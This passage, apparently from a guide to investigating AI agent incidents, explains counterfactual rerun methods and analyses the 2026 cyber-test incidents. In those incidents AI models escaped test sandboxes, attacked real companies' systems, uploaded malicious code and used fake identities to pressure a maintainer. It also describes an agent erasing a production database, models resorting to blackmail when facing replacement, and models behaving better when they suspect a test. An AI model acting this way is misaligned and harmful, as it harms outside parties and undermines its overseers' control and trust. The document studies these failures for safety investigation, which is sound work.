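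Sampling error widens the range further, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) notes that such bounds are subject to statistical uncertainty. With 100 reruns in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 52–71% for the first rate and 4–15% for the second. It is about 0.42 to 0.64 for the risk difference and about 0.74 to 0.93 for the lower bound on the probability of necessity. More reruns would narrow these intervals, but not the gap between 0.87 and 1.

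Even the cautious figure of 0.74 meets a common legal standard. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a factor to more than double the risk before holding someone responsible. If nothing else distorts the comparison, a factor that more than doubles the risk was more likely than not necessary for the harm. In the invented incident, the risk with the original result is almost eight times the risk with the edited one.

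A factor can have contributed to an incident even if its probability of necessity is low, because this measure is a version of the but-for test and has the same weaknesses. In epidemiology, Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without an exposure, from the larger group of cases to which the exposure contributed. If the empty table led the agent to the reset in a run where the error at step 7 would have done so anyway, the table contributed to the deletion but was not necessary for it.

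### Reusing the run's own luck

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what a particular run would have done by keeping its random numbers fixed. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, they use a sampling method called Gumbel-max. For each possible next token, the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token is chosen in proportion to its probability.

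Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at every token, so they can change a word and generate the rest of the text with the same random numbers. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because the rerun starts partway through the text and the numbers would go to the wrong tokens. In tests on 2,000 questions with two small open models, answers stayed closer to the originals with the old random numbers than with new ones. A small change could still have large effects. Renaming the captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve left the opening the same but changed the sad ending to a happy one.

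An investigator could apply this to the invented incident by editing the status result and reusing the random numbers from step 6 onwards. A single rerun would then seem to show whether the data would have survived in this particular run.

The objection is that the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Another standard method lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Chatzi and colleagues tried this too, and the altered texts differed more from the originals than with Gumbel-max. The order of the tokens along the line also matters. In an example from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), the same change turns outcome 2 into outcome 3 under one ordering and into outcome 4 under another. Each outcome has the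 same probability under both orderings, so no amount of data can show which ordering is right. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues accept that experiments can't settle the matter and suggest choosing the mechanism that gives the least variable estimates, which is convenient but provides no evidence about what would have happened.

Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. After a change, the outcome can switch from the observed one to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the observed one. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that stability can allow results it seems designed to exclude. In the paper's example, doctors know that a treatment never makes any patient worse, yet stability allows a patient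 who did fairly well without treatment to do badly with it. Stability can also fix the answer in advance, because Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes it implies monotonicity. If an investigator modelled the whole run as one choice between erasing the data and not erasing it, Gumbel-max would therefore always give 0.87, the bottom of the range.

If a provider had logged the sampling method and the state of its random number generator, an investigator could work out what that software would have produced. The result would be a fact about the software, but not a very informative one, because the random numbers are matched to tokens by position. If the agent's edited reasoning were five tokens longer, the number that originally helped to decide between resetting and asking would be used to choose an unrelated word.

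Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, make the related criticism that token-level methods always favour the token the model originally chose, even if its meaning has changed. They imagine a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in the next. If the agent hides from the bear, a token-level method makes it more likely to face the lion. Their method instead carries over a description of the action, such as "cautious". It needs only samples from the model, and it gave more consistent results in a text game and two writing tasks. But somebody has to choose the descriptions, and different ones could give different answers.

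Haugh and Singal address this by calculating the lowest and highest answers across all possible mechanisms. For an agent incident, reporting the range from 0.87 to 1 is likewise more honest than reporting a single figure based on a mechanism that nobody can test.

### When the recorded act was rare

Now suppose that only 3 of the 100 unchanged reruns erase the data, and none of the edited ones do. The estimated probability of necessity is 1, because no deletions occurred after the edit. The estimate is weak, because even if the true deletion rate after the edit were 1%, 100 reruns would still have a 37% chance of showing no deletions. Even if thousands more reruns confirmed the estimate, the original status result would explain only why a deletion was possible, since the agent read that same result in 97 of the 100 unchanged reruns without erasing the data.

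Before blaming chance, the investigator should check whether the reruns match the original conditions. A missing instruction or a different model version could make a common act look rare. If the conditions match, nothing in the record distinguishes the harmful run from the harmless ones, and chance is part of the explanation. Chance would not count as a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because background conditions outside the causal model can't be causes. The report therefore has to mention chance separately.

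Other factors still matter when chance plays a part. If a company gave its agents this task 10,000 times, a 3% risk would lead to about 300 deletions. The status result would explain why there were so many, and chance would explain why they happened in those runs and not in others. The company should judge a repair by the risk that remains after it, because the outcome of the next run will also depend on chance.

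### What the investigator may claim

With the original figures, the investigator can report that the agent erased the data in 62% of reruns with the recorded status result and in 8% of reruns where the result named the environment. If the original run was typical of the reruns with the recorded result, naming the environment would probably have prevented the erasure. The estimated probability is at least 0.87, or at least about 0.74 after allowing for sampling error.

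The edit changed what the agent read, and its reasoning and later actions may have changed for separate reasons. The reruns therefore do not establish that the inference at step 6 caused the deletion. Testing that would require editing the reasoning itself.

The production credential was a cause as well as the status result. Without the credential, the agent could not have erased the data, so the credential's probability of necessity is 1. Several factors can each have a probability of necessity close to 1, so these figures can add up to far more than 1 and can't serve as shares of the blame.

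## Designing reruns that change one factor at a time

Counterfactual reruns, like those that gave the deletion rates of 62% and 8% in the invented incident, require several choices. The investigator should make most of them before the first run. Otherwise, the investigator can easily settle on whichever choices give a striking result.

### Hypotheses and branch point

The investigator starts by writing down rival explanations and what each predicts. In the invented incident, the empty status table may have led the agent to believe it was in the test environment, or the agent may run any reset it finds after a migration fails, whatever the environment. Changing the status result to name production should prevent most deletions if the mistaken belief mattered, but should hardly change the deletion rate if the agent resets regardless. An edit can't help to choose between the explanations if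 both predict the same deletion rate.

Written predictions also protect against an error that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues call circular analysis in *Propensity Inference* (2026). Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that threatens a model with shutdown until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Some of the drop would have happened even with the threat left in, because they stopped rewriting when the amount of misbehaviour was high, partly by luck. An investigator who tries one edit after another runs a similar risk. With 20 edits that do nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Trial runs are good for finding a promising edit, but the reported rates should come from new runs.

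The reruns start at the branch point, which has to come before the agent reacts to the edited material. The status result arrives at step 5, so the reruns should start at step 6. If they started at step 9, the agent would read a result naming production, followed by its own old reasoning that this was the test environment.

To test a change to the developer's request, the investigator could branch as early as step 1. An early branch captures more of a factor's effects but adds noise, because runs diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed a web agent's chosen action at the first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs. In reruns from step 1 of the invented incident, the agent might never open the configuration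 file, and the investigator would learn nothing about the status table from those runs. A late branch requires rerunning fewer steps and stays close to the harmful decision, but by then the agent may be committed to a plan.

Reruns without any edit can show when the agent became committed to the deletion. Shah warns that resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. He recommends finding the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than sampling error. If reruns from step 8 often avoid the deletion but reruns from step 9 almost never do, the agent was committed once it had read the reset command.

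### A small edit and a neutral one

The edit should change only what the hypothesis is about. Here the investigator could add the line "environment: production" to the empty status result. Adding "WARNING: production data, do not modify" would test a fact and an instruction at the same time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a benchmark where one model tries to rescue another's failed run by replacing a single action. To avoid a similar problem, the benchmark deletes free-text comments from the replacement so that the rescuer can't pass advice to the agent.

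If a rerun changes the result of a status query in the transcript, the environment must match the change. Otherwise, an agent that repeats the query will get the old result and have two conflicting answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related problem, in which someone corrects an error in the transcript after the error has changed the agent's files. The agent then continues from a combination of history and files that could not have occurred. Branching before the error, or correcting both the transcript and the files, avoids this.

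As a control, the investigator adds an equally short line with no bearing on the hypothesis, such as "encoding: UTF-8", because any inserted text may change what a model does. In one experiment on its 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that the model backed off in 5.5% of unedited reruns and in 14% of those where its reasoning began with a neutral statement. The main comparison should therefore be between the informative edit and the neutral one. A third group with no edit shows whether the reruns still resemble the original run.

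Canale and Soulis use a different control, which they call a paired placebo. They replay the agent's original action through the same software and subtract its success rate from the replacement action's. This keeps the replacement from being credited with recoveries the agent would have made anyway. It doesn't control for the effect of unfamiliar text, because the agent reads nothing new in the placebo run.

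### Editing the reasoning

To test whether the inference at step 6 caused the reset, the investigator has to change the reasoning itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that writing a replacement by hand, such as "I can't tell which environment this is," can give misleading results.

Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which models facing replacement sometimes resort to blackmail. For each of four open models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.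 These had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

If a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the original reasoning didn't matter, because the model may have ignored text that didn't fit. For step 6, the investigator should sample continuations until several express doubt about the environment, then use those sentences, since any one of them may also differ from the original in other ways.

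The agent may also restate a deleted idea. It could lose the inference at step 6 and write it again at step 8. Macar and colleagues measured how many times they had to remove an idea before it stopped returning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while statements of a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Their measure of the effect uses only continuations in which the idea never returned. Those continuations may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned edits.

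Resampling a sentence instead of editing it often produces one with the same meaning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that this can distort estimates of the original sentence's importance, and favors counting only replacements with a different meaning.

### Outcome, tools and graders

The investigator next defines the harm precisely, for example as "a command that erases production tables within ten actions of the branch point", and should also decide how to count runs that crash. If 62 of 100 runs delete the data and 8 crash, the rate is 62% if crashes count as harmless and 67% if they are excluded.

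Sampling only the next action is cheap and needs no tools, but an agent that first lists the tables and then erases them would count as harmless. Longer reruns capture such cases, and the investigator has to supply a result for every new tool call. There are several ways to do this:

- **A disposable copy of the environment.** Commands have their real effects, so this is the best choice for a database incident if someone can rebuild the relevant conditions, including the empty status table.
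- **Recorded replies.** *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes changing one of a model's answers in a finished conversation and then replaying the user's later messages. Every run receives the same messages, but a real user might have responded differently to the new answer.
- **Replies written by a language model.** Anthropic used this method for its longer reruns. It can handle any request, but Anthropic warns that the imitation is imperfect and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour.

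*CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes programming and arithmetic tasks after a repair, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict whether the repaired run would succeed, without running the tools. That prediction has the same weakness as a judgement made from reading the log.

Where possible, it is better to grade reruns with a rule than with a human or model judge. For example, a program can check whether the tables still exist. Canale and Soulis tested their checker on 720 tasks, confirming that it passed a correct solution and failed an agent that did nothing. Questions such as "Did the agent recognise the risk?" require a human or a model. Human graders are slow but useful for checking a sample of a model's grades. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their model graders a specific description of the behaviour in each scenario, such as suppressing a particular message, and revised the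 instructions until errors were rare.

A grader's errors distort a comparison less when its error rates are the same in every group. Suppose a grader misses 10% of deletions and wrongly reports a deletion in 5% of harmless runs. The true rates of 62% and 8% would then appear as about 58% and 12%, shrinking the difference from 54 points to 46. The error rates may differ between groups if the grader can see the edit or the agent's reasoning, so it should see only the commands and their results whenever these are enough to decide the outcome.

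### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the rates the investigator needs to tell apart. For rates p1 and p2 with average p̄, the usual approximation for each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Telling 60% from 40% takes about 97 runs per group, and telling 5% from 1% takes about 284. For 62% and 8%, the formula gives only 11 per group, although the approximation is rough for so few runs.

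Small samples are especially misleading when the failure never occurs. If an agent's true deletion rate were 5.8%, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of deleting nothing in 50 runs. Fifty runs without a deletion therefore don't rule out a rate near 6%, which few companies would accept for their production database.

Each run should use new random draws, not the original ones as in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026).

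The report should give the counts, the rates and a confidence interval for each rate. Shah uses Wilson intervals, which work well for rates near 0 or 100%, and finds the interval for a difference between rates by bootstrapping, or recalculating the difference on many random resamples of the results. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to percentage-point differences. They argue that a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four points. But either rise means four more deletions per 100 runs, so percentage points are more useful to a company estimating its losses. Readers can calculate both measures from the counts.

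### Two factors at once

Suppose the company asks whether an explicit rule against resetting the production database would have saved the data. The investigator adds such a rule to the agent's instructions and runs all four combinations of the rule and the edited status result, with 100 reruns each from step 6. The invented deletion rates are:

| | No prohibition | Explicit prohibition |
|---|---|---|
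| Original status result | 62% | 40% |
| Status result names production | 8% | 5% |

Naming the environment alone prevents 54 of the 62 deletions (87%), and the prohibition alone prevents 22 (35%). These percentages add up to more than 100, but the two changes together prevent only 57 deletions (92%).

Some deletions count towards both percentages because either change alone would have prevented them. If neither change ever causes a deletion, there are at least 19 of these among the 62 (54 + 22 − 57 = 19). There could be as many as 22, in which case preventing another 3 deletions would require both changes.

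Shapley values are one way to divide the credit between the two changes. Naming the environment prevents 54 deletions if it comes first and 35 if the prohibition is already there, for an average of 44.5. The prohibition prevents 22 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 12.5. These averages add up to 57, the number of deletions the two changes prevent together. But the averages would be the same whether 19 deletions could be prevented by either change alone, or 22 could and another 3 required both. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) makes the general criticism that Shapley values don't separate effects that either factor could produce from effects that require both.

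The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the prohibition's effect drops from 22 to 3 once the status result names production. In relative terms, its effect is about the same in both rows, cutting the deletion rate by 35% in one and 38% in the other. It prevents fewer deletions in the second row mainly because there are fewer to prevent.

With 100 runs per combination, the 95% interval for the 19-point interaction is roughly 4 to 34 points. One hundred runs are too few to show that the prohibition helps when the status result names production, since distinguishing 8% from 5% would take about 1,060 runs per group. The experiment also leaves steps 1 to 5 unchanged, so it doesn't test whether an agent that had the prohibition from the start would have avoided using the production credential.

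Single-factor results can be even further from adding up to the whole effect. If the developer would have refused the reset, the credential and the lack of an approval rule would each score 100%. In the earlier example with two reviewing models, each approval would score zero, because the other was enough on its own. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, deals with such cases by comparing the harm prevented by removing all the agents at once with the harm prevented by removing them one at a time.

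Testing every combination of factors soon becomes impractical, because 12 factors with two settings each have 4,096 combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues studied 12 factors by setting each one at random in every run, so that each run provided evidence about all of them. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios and estimated each factor's effect with logistic regression. Their main equation has no interaction terms, so it would not identify two factors that were harmful only in combination.

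### Where reruns go wrong

An edit can carry a hint that is not part of the hypothesis. The prohibition in the two-factor experiment mentions the production database, and that mention alone might lead the agent to check where it is connected. Another group could receive a sentence that mentions production but forbids nothing, such as "The production database has its own server." If deletions fall almost as far in that group as in the group given the prohibition, the mention was probably responsible. Large differences in results between wordings of the same rule would also suggest an unintended hint.

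The agent's earlier mistakes remain in the transcript and may influence what it does next. By step 6, the invented agent has already connected with the production credential. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved the same wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or its memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often, which suggests that models are less likely to correct text they appear to have written.

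After a factor is removed from the prompt, its effects may also remain in the reasoning that followed. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied parts of this reasoning into prompts without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An investigator can check for this by branching earlier, or by replacing the agent's earlier steps with harmless ones of the same length. For step 4, the investigator could edit the record to show that the scaffold had opened the connection. If the deletion rate then falls sharply, the agent's own history was part of the cause.

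A model may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently. This is a bigger problem if the edit affects how suspicious the model is. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, changes such as adding a conflict between the model's goals and its users' shifted the odds that Claude 4.5 models would mention being tested, by up to about a factor of two. The investigator should therefore count such remarks in each group. Making the environment more realistic and repeating the experiment is safer than discarding the suspicious runs, because the edit may have influenced which runs those are, and a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

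A change of model version can look like the effect of an edit. If the unedited runs took place in March and the edited ones in May, an update in April could explain the difference. Mixing the edited and unedited runs in random order prevents this and also spreads changes in server load across the groups. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) identifies these changes as something a replay has to control. Repeating some unedited runs at the end can reveal an update partway through. If the provider has already retired the version involved in the incident, the reruns are evidence about its successor, and investigators should state this in their report.

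The last common error is to treat repeated samples as separate incidents. One hundred reruns from step 6 are good evidence of what this agent does after this transcript, but they can't show how often agents in general delete databases. Pooling samples from several branch points doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an investigator takes 10 samples from each of 10 points, and half the variation in outcomes is between points. The 100 samples are then worth only about 18 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Anthropic noted the same problem in its follow-up questions to Mythos 5, where more answers from the same actions would have added little precision. Investigators can detect the problem by checking whether rates differ between branch points by more than chance would explain. Adding incidents is a better way to estimate a rate across incidents than adding reruns. Canale and Soulis did this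 by testing 62 failures with five continuations each.

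## How reruns changed the explanation of the 2026 cyber-test incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave two explanations for the same incidents. The first, based mainly on what the models had written, was that the tests were badly configured. Researchers then reran the models from edited transcripts, and the results led Anthropic to blame the models as well.

### The July account

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched its own security tests and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's network and find hidden data. The models had internet access, contrary to their instructions, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company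 that built the exercises.

Opus 4.7 attacked the real company whose name resembled its target's, and Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. The internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was simulated. It also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped. Anthropic took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not prove it.

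Reruns can test two predictions of the July account. If a false belief caused the attacks, evidence that the internet was real should have made them less common. If the newest model stopped because it recognised a real company, it should usually stop at that point in reruns.

Neither prediction held up well. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or selectively reading evidence in ways that justified their actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, which it had not yet studied as closely. This incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

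### Telling Mythos 5 that the internet was real

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from two points in its transcript. At the first, action 58, it was exploring the systems it could reach and had done no harm. At the second, action 67, it was about to commit to uploading the package. The researchers edited the preceding tool output, or added new output, so that details such as security certificates pointed more clearly to the real internet or to a simulation. The model then took five more turns.

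When the model saw signs of a real system in reruns from action 67, the share in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. Regardless of the evidence it read, it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns from action 67 and roughly 74% to 89% of reruns from action 58. In one rerun, it continued after writing that it might be looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation".

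These results count against the July account, but they don't show that belief was irrelevant. A model could write "might be real" while still considering a simulation more likely. Continuing despite that doubt would be reckless, because it risked harming strangers.

When the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used its original route to upload the package. But in 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

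In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reasoning.

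The model may have continued because the edited transcript made the rule seem unimportant, not because the rule was further back. The turns after the reminder probably came from the original transcript, since a model writing them afresh would usually have stopped at once. If so, the edited transcript showed an agent that had received the rule and then broken it for three turns.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

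Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real website, so more evidence of that was unlikely to stop it. The researchers therefore tested its apparent assumption that the attack was authorised.

In unedited reruns, the model acted against the site 69% of the time. In 48% of all reruns it only read pages or user data, and in 21% it went further, for example by changing data or trying to get around a login. A domain registration record showing an established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

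These percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If the original run was typical of the unedited ones, the probability that the attack depended on the lack of such a banner is at least 0.67, before allowing for sampling error. The registration record serves as a rough control. The operator's note is weaker evidence about the cause, because it shows that the model would follow a direct order but not what it had assumed without one.

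When the researchers replayed key moments, the model's reasoning included unprompted questions about site ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. A prompt that listed the permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident, as Anthropic had already suggested in July.

### A stop that rarely happened again

The most encouraging part of the July account was that the internal model had stopped. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

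Recognising that the situation was real still affected the model's behaviour. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But the record of a single run had made an uncommon response look like the model's normal behaviour.

The model might still have stopped later. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would have been 43%. If its decisions were closely correlated, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

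Other reruns suggest that the model continued partly because it had no accepted way to give up. In these, the researchers told the model it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if its environment had failed. It did so within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. When they restarted it from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns.

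In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the scaffold prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system. Here too, the evidence supports the July account, since a working exit command might have prevented the harm without any change to the model.

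### The same model in AISI's tests

Anthropic's prompts had given the models false information about internet access. That could not explain what Mythos 5 did in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had enabled internet access on purpose.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, seven models had worked on a capture-the-flag challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

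In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. It used fake identities to press the maintainer for approval, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI listed several contributing factors in August and did not choose a root cause:

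- The agent kept looking for new routes when the permitted ones failed.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the rules.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people or to limit its use of the internet.

The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. It may still have made the behaviour more likely. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty prompt.

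Ten runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents would do this, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had simply lacked the relevant facts. They compacted its transcript from just before it submitted the code, as the original scaffold had done. The compacted text described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", which they replaced with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including statements that the accounts were out of scope and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Each run lasted up to 50 turns and used simulated tool results.

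The agent continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so neither the misleading words nor the missing facts were necessary for it to continue from this point. The words may still have mattered earlier in the original run. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number to 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

In Anthropic's experiments, a single line identifying a host as real stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route, but AISI's clarifications had no such effect. Their placement may partly explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary that still listed the attack among the model's own planned next steps.

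### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises resembling the incidents to test whether models would reach the same point without being shown an incident's earlier steps. In both, a language model simulated the environment. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

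| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The order of the models is more informative than their rates. AISI measured a narrower outcome than Anthropic did, and Anthropic's simulator tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic's rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before they finished. Both sets of results still put Mythos 5 far above the two models released after it.

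In Anthropic's tests of whether models would try to leave their sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5, trying in 70% of runs compared with 59%. The problem also appeared in OpenAI's models. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an incident much like Opus 4.7's, in which OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company.

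Anthropic and AISI differ on why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible. Its main evidence is an experiment with a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training. The researchers continued training this copy with more alignment exercises, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same copy, scored 4.

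Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident that the low rates show what the newer Claude models would do in a real security exercise. These models wrote much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise might be a test of alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. The newer models may therefore have behaved well because they recognised the test.

Anthropic's training experiment does not settle the matter, because it also measured behaviour in simulated scenarios. The extra training might have made the model less biased, better at recognising tests, or both.

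A model that thinks its environment is simulated may see no harm in attacking, while one that thinks its alignment is being tested has a reason to hold back. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, but still attempted delivery in almost a third.

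One way to measure the effect of awareness would be to tell Mythos 5 that an exercise might be a test of alignment. If its attack rate then fell close to that of Mythos 5.1, awareness alone could explain most of the gap between the two models. If the rate barely changed, improved training would be a more likely explanation.

### Access, disposition and training

Open internet access was necessary for all of these incidents, because without it the agents could not have reached anyone outside the tests. But it was not sufficient, since AISI found no unsanctioned action on the live internet in 112 of its 122 runs. In September, Anthropic still described the configuration error as the "proximate cause" of its own incidents, although it had added a second cause.

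Anthropic tested whether the model's disposition was also necessary by giving the recorded transcripts to other models and sampling their next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 15%, and Opus 5 in none. If the original run was typical, the probability that Mythos 5.1 would not have gone ahead at that turn in Mythos 5's place is at least 0.81. Most of the older models went ahead in 33% to 47% of reruns, so the lower bound on the same probability for them is only about 0.4 to 0.6.

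Whether a different model would have helped also depends on the incident. At the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always did the same, so using Opus 5 instead would probably not have helped. These comparisons cover a single turn, and each replacement model was given another model's reasoning. Still, they support the view that the Mythos 5 incident required both an open connection and a model unusually willing to use it.

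Another condition was that the tests ran without Claude Code's classifier, a safeguard that can deny dangerous actions. Anthropic applied it to the recorded transcripts and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again.

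Anthropic also searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms, such as reasoning that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not steadily reinforcing them.

In a closer match, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mainly in computer tasks whose intended solution was broken. The websites in those tasks really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But this behaviour also became less common during training.

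The most specific suspected cause is Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without early alignment exercises. Anthropic had also trained a version with the exercises, but chose the one without them partly because employees found it much more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake and says that this probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The evidence for that is suggestive but indirect. When Anthropic compared the two versions, the released one did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs. The later experiment that reduced biased reasoning used a broader set of exercises, so it doesn't show what the early set would have done. Anthropic had also penalised only the released version for asking unnecessary questions, which may have made it less likely to stop and ask about scope.

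Järviniemi and colleagues propose a more general cause: training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and AISI was investigating its own test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with METR. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

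## Competing explanations of the 2025 Replit database deletion

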